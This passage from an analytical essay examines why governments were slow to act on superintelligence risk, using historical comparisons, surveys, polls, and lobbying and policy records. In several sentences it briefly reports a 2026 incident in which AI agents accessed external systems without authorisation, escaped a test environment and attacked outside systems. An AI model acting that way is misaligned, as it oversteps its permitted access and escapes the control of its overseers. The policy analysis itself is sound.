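But the High Commissioner can speak without a claimant, and the UN Human Rights Committee can publish a general comment or question a government during its regular reviews. The committee condemned nuclear weapons in 1984 without waiting for a case. Some people in the human rights field also noticed the risk from AI early. *Existential risk or tool for inclusive prosperity* (2023), from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, reported that some scientists considered uncontrolled AI as urgent a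 threat as nuclear war, and criticised governments and companies for neglecting human rights in their plans for AI.

The strongest evidence is from September 2026, when Türk and Parliament's Joint Committee both addressed the risk although no court had ruled that human rights law covers it. They could have done so under the same mandates in 2023. The law can explain some of their caution, but most of the delay probably came from competing priorities, limited expertise and doubt about whether the danger was real.

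## Why official bodies moved when they did

Governments took about 30 years after Vernor Vinge's 1993 warning to set up a public institute for advanced AI, roughly as long as they took to respond to climate change. Most of what they have done came in two bursts, in 2023 and in the second half of 2026. The lack of anything to observe is the explanation that best fits both the long wait and the bursts. Competition between countries and companies best explains why so few of the resulting measures are binding.

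### How the delay compares

The length of the delay depends on the starting date, which is debatable. Good described the intelligence explosion in 1965, but he was recommending it. Climate science began similarly. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that carbon dioxide from burning coal could warm the planet, and he looked forward to the milder weather. The table therefore starts from an early warning rather than from the idea. For climate change, this is a 1957 paper by Roger Revelle and Hans Suess that described carbon emissions as a vast experiment on the planet. For nuclear weapons, it is 1944, when the physicist Niels Bohr told Roosevelt and Churchill that a secret bomb would lead to an arms race. The figures in brackets are years since the warning.

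| Danger | Warning | Official naming | Institution | Binding national rule | Treaty limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 1944 | 1945, American, British and Canadian declaration (1) | 1946, UN Atomic Energy Commission (2) | 1946, US Atomic Energy Act (2) | 1963, ban on most nuclear tests (19) |
| Climate change | 1957 | 1965, report by President Johnson's science advisers (8) | 1988, UN climate panel (31) | 1990, Finland's carbon tax (33) | 1997, Kyoto Protocol (40) |
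| Superintelligence | 1993 | 2016, White House report (23) | 2023, Britain's taskforce (30) | 2023, US reporting duty (30) | None after 33 years |

Officials were unusually slow to name the risk from superintelligence, but then moved faster than they had on climate change. They named the risk in 2016, 14 years after Bostrom's 2002 paper and 51 years after Good's 1965 paper. They founded an institution seven years later, in 2023.

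The nuclear comparison makes governments look more responsive than they are, because they had built the bomb themselves and had seen it destroy two cities. Counting from the first public demonstration may be fairer. The UN set up its atomic commission about five months after Hiroshima, and Britain announced its taskforce about five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. On this evidence, officials can react quickly to something they can see but rarely act on an argument alone.

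A delay that is normal for governments can still be dangerous, because they may get no second attempt with superintelligence. With global warming, a government that starts late can still prevent part of the damage.

### Whether waiting was reasonable

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not act on estimates of extinction risk, because a government must be able to justify its policies to the people whose freedom it restricts, and nobody can justify these estimates. Insurers can count past car accidents, but there are no past cases of extinction by AI. Astronomers can calculate the chance of a deadly asteroid from physics and observations of many smaller ones, but no comparable theory predicts how AI and its regulation will develop. The estimates therefore rest on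 personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

Their main example is a forecasting tournament from late 2022, in which participants spent months trying to persuade each other. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median specialist forecaster put it at 0.38%. Past accuracy does not show which group to believe, because scoring barely penalizes people who exaggerate very rare dangers. With one common scoring method, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to tell a perfect forecaster from one who never gives a figure below 1%.

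Narayanan and Kapoor still favour government policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, but they oppose restrictions on AI development because they think these would probably make the risk worse. In a longer 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations change slowly. That would give governments time to adapt.

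A reader who commented on the first essay pointed out that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it either. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about AI doomsday, relies on the basic risk-management rule that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that such reasoning turns into Pascal's wager, in which a tiny chance of an infinite loss outweighs everything else. Their objection is a good reply to someone who fears a one-in-a-billion chance, but it is less convincing here because even the sceptical forecasters' estimate of 0.38% is about one in 260. Narayanan and Kapoor would not trust that number either, though.

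The argument about slow adoption mainly concerns harm from AI in use. It does not cover a model that causes damage from inside its developer's test, as one did in July 2026.

It was probably reasonable for governments not to restrict AI development before about 2022, when no system came close to escaping control. But before 2023 almost all of them neglected cheap precautions, such as incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and a few officials who could test a model. These would have helped with ordinary faults too, so they pass Narayanan and Kapoor's own test.

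### Two bursts of activity

Governments acted in 2023 without a disaster to prompt them. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. Within a year of ChatGPT's release, Guterres, von der Leyen and Sunak had all spoken about the risk, Britain and the United States had announced institutes, Biden had imposed a reporting duty, and 28 countries had signed the Bletchley Declaration.

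In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 local elected officials in spring 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and put the same questions to 504 a year later, after it. Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74%, and among Republicans from 43% to 68%. The share who expected AI's overall effect by 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%.

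The researchers cannot rule out other causes, and the second survey took place in the same weeks as the public warnings from Hinton and others. Most questions were about surveillance, jobs and misinformation, and the officials ran towns and counties rather than countries. Still, the survey shows politicians changing their minds about AI in a year when it had caused no catastrophe.

The interest then faded. By early 2026 the summits had dropped the language of catastrophe, and Trump had revoked the reporting duty.

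The second burst of official activity followed OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that AI agents had accessed external systems without authorisation. Türk referred to the existential risk about seven weeks later, and the British human rights committee published its recommendation a week after that. By the end of November, Finland and Norway had launched their call for control of advanced AI, Macron had organised the Paris Call, and Burnham had made human control his aim for the G20.

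Türk used escape from a test environment as his example of AI that is too powerful, and the UN's technology envoy cited such incidents as a reason for the Barbados summit. The Next Web reports that 15 US state attorneys general demanded that evidence about the July incident be preserved. It also observes that the argument for red lines, once based on extrapolation, now rests partly on incident reports.

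Amodei's call for a slowdown cannot have caused the first of these moves, because he published it on 12 September, after Türk's speech and after Sobel had introduced his bill to ban superintelligence. Some of the activity would have happened anyway. The human rights committee had questioned Yampolskiy about superintelligence in December 2025, the House of Lords had debated it in January, and the UN panel was already at work. The incidents probably sped up work already under way and gave cautious officials something concrete to cite.

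### Nothing had happened yet

Officials may have waited because they had no incident to respond to. For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed 16 people who worked on AI or biotechnology policy, including staff from the British government, the US Congress, the UN and the European Commission. Several thought governments only improve their defences after a disaster. In late 2019, shortly before Covid-19 began spreading, one adviser said the world would treat pandemics as the United States had treated terrorism before September 2001, and that by the time something happened it would be too late.

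Sixteen people found through the researchers' own contacts cannot represent all policymakers. But they gave these interviews before ChatGPT existed, so they were not explaining the delay over AI with hindsight.

Officials acted in 2023 without a disaster, so they did not need one to act. A better explanation is that they needed something they could observe for themselves. Anyone could type a question into ChatGPT and see that it answered in fluent English. The 2026 incidents were also small compared with an existential catastrophe, and the agents' behavior alarmed people more than the damage did.

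The looser version also explains why interest faded in 2024 and 2025, when chatbots had become familiar and nothing frightening had happened. It does not explain why a 2016 White House report named the risk, but that report also said the risk should have little effect on policy.

Incidents did not guarantee strong measures either. In the 2023 burst of official activity, the United States gained a binding duty and an institute without an incident to prompt them, while the 2026 burst had produced mostly speeches, bills and voluntary pledges by December.

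### The embarrassment of science fiction

Superintelligence sounds like science fiction, and some of the first people to predict it were eccentric. One of Nathan and Hyams' interviewees said that talk of global catastrophic risk scares senior leaders and sounds "too far out", and suggested calling it "tail end risk mitigation" instead. Another hoped that within a few years he could tell a four-star general what he worked on without being looked at "like I'm a doomsday prepper".

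If embarrassment held officials back, we would expect them to act once respected people spoke up. The events of 2023 partly fit this. Bengio signed the pause letter in March, Hinton left Google that spring, and when Guterres raised the matter in June, he attributed the warning to scientists. But Britain announced its taskforce a few weeks before the one-sentence statement on extinction, so officials there were not waiting for it.

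Surprisingly, there is no sign that scandals among the early advocates made officials more reluctant. Bankman-Fried's fraud became public in November 2022 and Bostrom's old email in January 2023, just before governments started to act. Most ministers had probably never heard of either man's connection to the subject.

The fictional origins may not be much of a handicap. Leo Szilard had read H. G. Wells's 1914 novel featuring atomic bombs before he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A Minnesota truck driver told the Associated Press in October 2026 that people relate to *The Terminator*, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). But familiar stories can also mislead. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* quotes an academic who said that the vivid scenarios in Tegmark's and Bostrom's books are easy to talk about, but the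 greatest risk may lie elsewhere.

Embarrassment therefore explains how officials talked about the risk better than it explains when they acted on it. A recent example is Burnham's November announcement, which describes a loss of human control without mentioning extinction.

### Attention taken by present harms

Officials were also busy with the harm AI was already doing. If that caused the delay, the bodies that worked hardest on present harms should have been the last to take up superintelligence. Human rights bodies fit this prediction, but the EU does not. Most of its AI Act deals with present harms, yet the EU introduced binding duties concerning loss of control before Britain did.

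Experts gave officials no clear ranking to follow. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts which three of 24 types of AI risk worried them most for the years to 2030. Only 27% chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most common answer. Concentration of power came next with 24%, and 22% chose disinformation.

Critics such as Timnit Gebru feared the opposite effect, that warnings about extinction would take attention away from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments during 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. One group read five news items about AI as an existential threat, a second about immediate harms and a third about benefits, while a control group read nothing. The items were real headlines and opening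 text that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone the same. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was and how much it would matter.

The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment the rating of AI's capability to cause such harms rose by 0.18 points. Participants in the third experiment thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they saw.

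One result does support the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. The result narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests, and it did not appear again in the larger third experiment. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so an occasional chance result is unsurprising.

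The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people care less about biased software. They provide little evidence about officials, who, unlike survey participants, have to divide money and parliamentary time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the effect on agendas, funding and regulators' attention is still an open question. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) doubts that the warnings caused the boom in AI investment that critics complain about. It suggests a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT caused the boom, which then led to the warnings.

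Officials often speak as if the two concerns compete. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee thought in early 2024 that apocalyptic concerns were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers, though it could not rule out a catastrophe. In February 2026, less than five months before the July incident, AI minister Kanishka Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026) hearing that the Bletchley Park summit had been an "insular, elite conversation" among about 250 people. He found the New Delhi summit's focus on harms people were already experiencing helpful.

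Present harms probably crowded out superintelligence at summits and in ministers' schedules, where time is short. But they cannot explain the bursts of official attention in 2023 and 2026, because those harms had not become less pressing.

### Competition and company lobbying

Governments may hold back from binding rules because they want their own AI companies to win. If so, countries with the leading companies should talk about the risk but avoid such rules, and on the whole they have. The United States named the risk first and founded an institute early, but then repealed its only federal duty on developers. The EU, which has few of the leading companies, has the strictest law. China's warnings about loss of control appear in non-binding guidance.

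Competition between jurisdictions has the same effect within a country. A non-profit director interviewed by Nathan and Hyams said that a place that regulates alone may simply drive businesses elsewhere.

California's Senate Bill 1047 is the clearest case of lobbying. The bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, included a shutdown requirement and covered models that cost over $100 million to train. Hinton, Bengio and Musk supported it, and after some amendments Anthropic thought its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. OpenAI, Google, Meta, several venture capital firms, and some academics and Democratic members of Congress opposed it.

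Newsom objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, which could give the public a false sense of security because smaller models might be just as dangerous. This was a serious objection, but it probably wasn't decisive, because the law he signed a year later also selects models by the amount of computing used to train them. The 2025 law dropped the shutdown requirement, and companies found it easier to accept. This is consistent with their opposition having mattered, although nobody outside the governor's office can be sure.

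The companies' lobbying does not always succeed. In 2025 they used their influence with the Trump administration to promote a ten-year ban on state AI rules, but the Senate rejected it 99 to 1, according to ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026). That August, investors and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a new political fund, Leading the Future. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that the fund claimed to have raised $125 million by the end of the year.

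Supporters of regulation set up their own fund, and Anthropic contributed to it. ynet, citing Politico, reports that groups in favour of regulation spent $44.4 million on the 2026 midterm elections, while the industry's supporters spent $27.9 million. The pro-regulation groups' best-known candidate, Alex Bores of New York, lost his primary, although they spent $19 million on his race and their opponents spent $8 million. Companies and investors now fund lobbying on both sides.

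Although competition explains the form of the measures well, it explains their timing badly because it never went away. The rivalry between OpenAI and Google was most intense in 2023, when governments first acted, and the United States and China were still racing when they agreed to talk in 2026.

### Elections and a benefit that everyone shares

A politician who faces voters every few years has little reason to spend money on a danger that may arrive decades later. Safety is also a global public good, as Bostrom pointed out, so each government can hope that another will pay. Given these incentives, we would expect governments to spend little, and leaders to act only when they think the danger is near.

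The first prediction is wrong about Britain, which pays for about three-quarters of the spending by public institutes with known budgets. Britain may gain benefits it does not have to share, such as influence, expertise and a role as host. The prediction fits treaties better, since no government has accepted a limit on how capable AI may become.

The second prediction fits fairly well. In 2016, American officials thought general AI was decades away and left their policies unchanged. By late 2026, Amodei was warning of serious damage within a year. Most leaders in office would still be serving then, so they can no longer use their short terms as an excuse.

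Voter opposition does not seem to have held official bodies back. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the Center for AI Safety's sentence about extinction when YouGov read it to them in July 2023. The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns on AI safety, commissioned the poll. Agreement was lower, at about 40%, in a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates.

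Three years later most Americans were still worried. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. It also found that 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. While 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, 47% wanted them to slow down and 14% were content with the current pace (full breakdown in El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported a similar preference for slowing AI down over stopping it. Mousicos's *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026) reported that by late October more than half of American voters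 opposed letting companies build superintelligent AI.

The answers depend heavily on the question. When pollsters for ABC News and the *Washington Post* asked people to rate several dangers, 33% saw a high risk of human extinction from AI, compared with 65% for job losses and 73% for hacking, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Someone can be "somewhat concerned" about extinction and still not rate the risk as high.

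Campaigners sometimes overstate their poll results too. In the Future of Life Institute's own poll, 64% opposed developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe, and 5% favoured the current unregulated development. Hardin records that Tegmark used the 5% figure to claim that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. That 95% includes people who are unsure or want some milder rule.

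None of these polls shows a rise in public concern large enough to explain why officials acted in one year and not another. The share of Quinnipiac respondents who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was about the same in September 2026 as in March, before the July incident.

The obstacle may have been that voters agreed with the warnings but did not demand action. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested different messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about existential risk mobilised people least in every demographic group, while those about jobs and children did best. Campaigners seem to have drawn the same conclusion by the 2026 midterms, when they talked mainly about jobs, child safety and data centres. It is unclear how much AI affected people's votes. Days before the election, HR NEWS reported that polls did not show voters ranking AI high among the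 issues deciding their vote. ynet later cited exit polls in which 56% called AI and data centres a major or deciding factor, though many of them may have been concerned about electricity bills and noise.

Members of Congress could ignore the extinction risk in 2023 without losing many votes, and perhaps they still can. A party would have more to gain by promising to protect workers from AI.

### A risk in nobody's remit

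Agencies work on the problems assigned to them, and until 2023 no one had assigned superintelligence to any agency. An official with experience at the UN told Nathan and Hyams that international civil servants respond to member states' mandates, the 24-hour news cycle and rival agencies. Renata Dwan told Goldberg that people often criticise the UN as reactive because it needs enough agreement among its members before it can address an issue.

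In the February hearing, Baroness Chakrabarti asked Narayan which British regulators could block an AI system before anyone used it. He could point only to the conditions in a 2025 law on automated decisions. He said most other regulators check for compliance after a system is released. This can work for a mortgage program, but it is no use against a system that nobody can recall.

If this explanation is right, people with a general responsibility should speak before specialist agencies do, as they did. The early statements came from a White House committee, a prime minister, a Commission president and a Secretary-General, while data protection and equality regulators kept to their own subjects. Work should also continue once somebody has the job of doing it. Britain's institute has kept studying loss of control under three prime ministers and through a change of name, whereas nobody had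 the job of following up the 2016 White House report.

But mandates did not change just before either burst of activity, so changes in mandate cannot have started the bursts. Mandates explain why the silence persisted and why the 2023 burst had lasting effects.

Many politicians also knew little about the subject. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023), which YouGov carried out, found that only 23% of British MPs felt they understood what AI would mean for citizens and society. In Hatz and colleagues' surveys, 52% of the local American officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, and 57% thought they were unlikely to have to make any in the next few years. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that even among AI experts, those who knew least about AI safety worried least. This may mean that knowledge causes concern, or that people who are already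 concerned read more about AI safety.

The campaign group ControlAI says that most lawmakers had never heard of superintelligence, and that it has briefed more than 300 of them in four countries since November 2024. It has an interest in making these claims, but the parliamentary record supports part of what it says. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, a post on an effective altruism forum, describes how the group started with no contacts in Parliament and wrote to members to offer a briefing.

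On 18 March 2026, four months before the July disclosure, MPs from several parties proposed an amendment, drafted with the group's help, that would have given ministers last-resort powers over data centres and AI models. According to the same post, 11 MPs sponsored the amendment, which would also have required a government report on AI emergencies that considered superintelligence as a threat to national security.

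The amendment and the Lords debates that January are the best evidence that persistent campaigning can get politicians to name the risk and propose laws without a new product or an incident to prompt them. The campaigning had less effect on ministers. By February they had sought powers to bring more chatbots under online safety law, but they did not propose powers to inspect AI companies and test their products until October, after AI agents had attacked outside systems.
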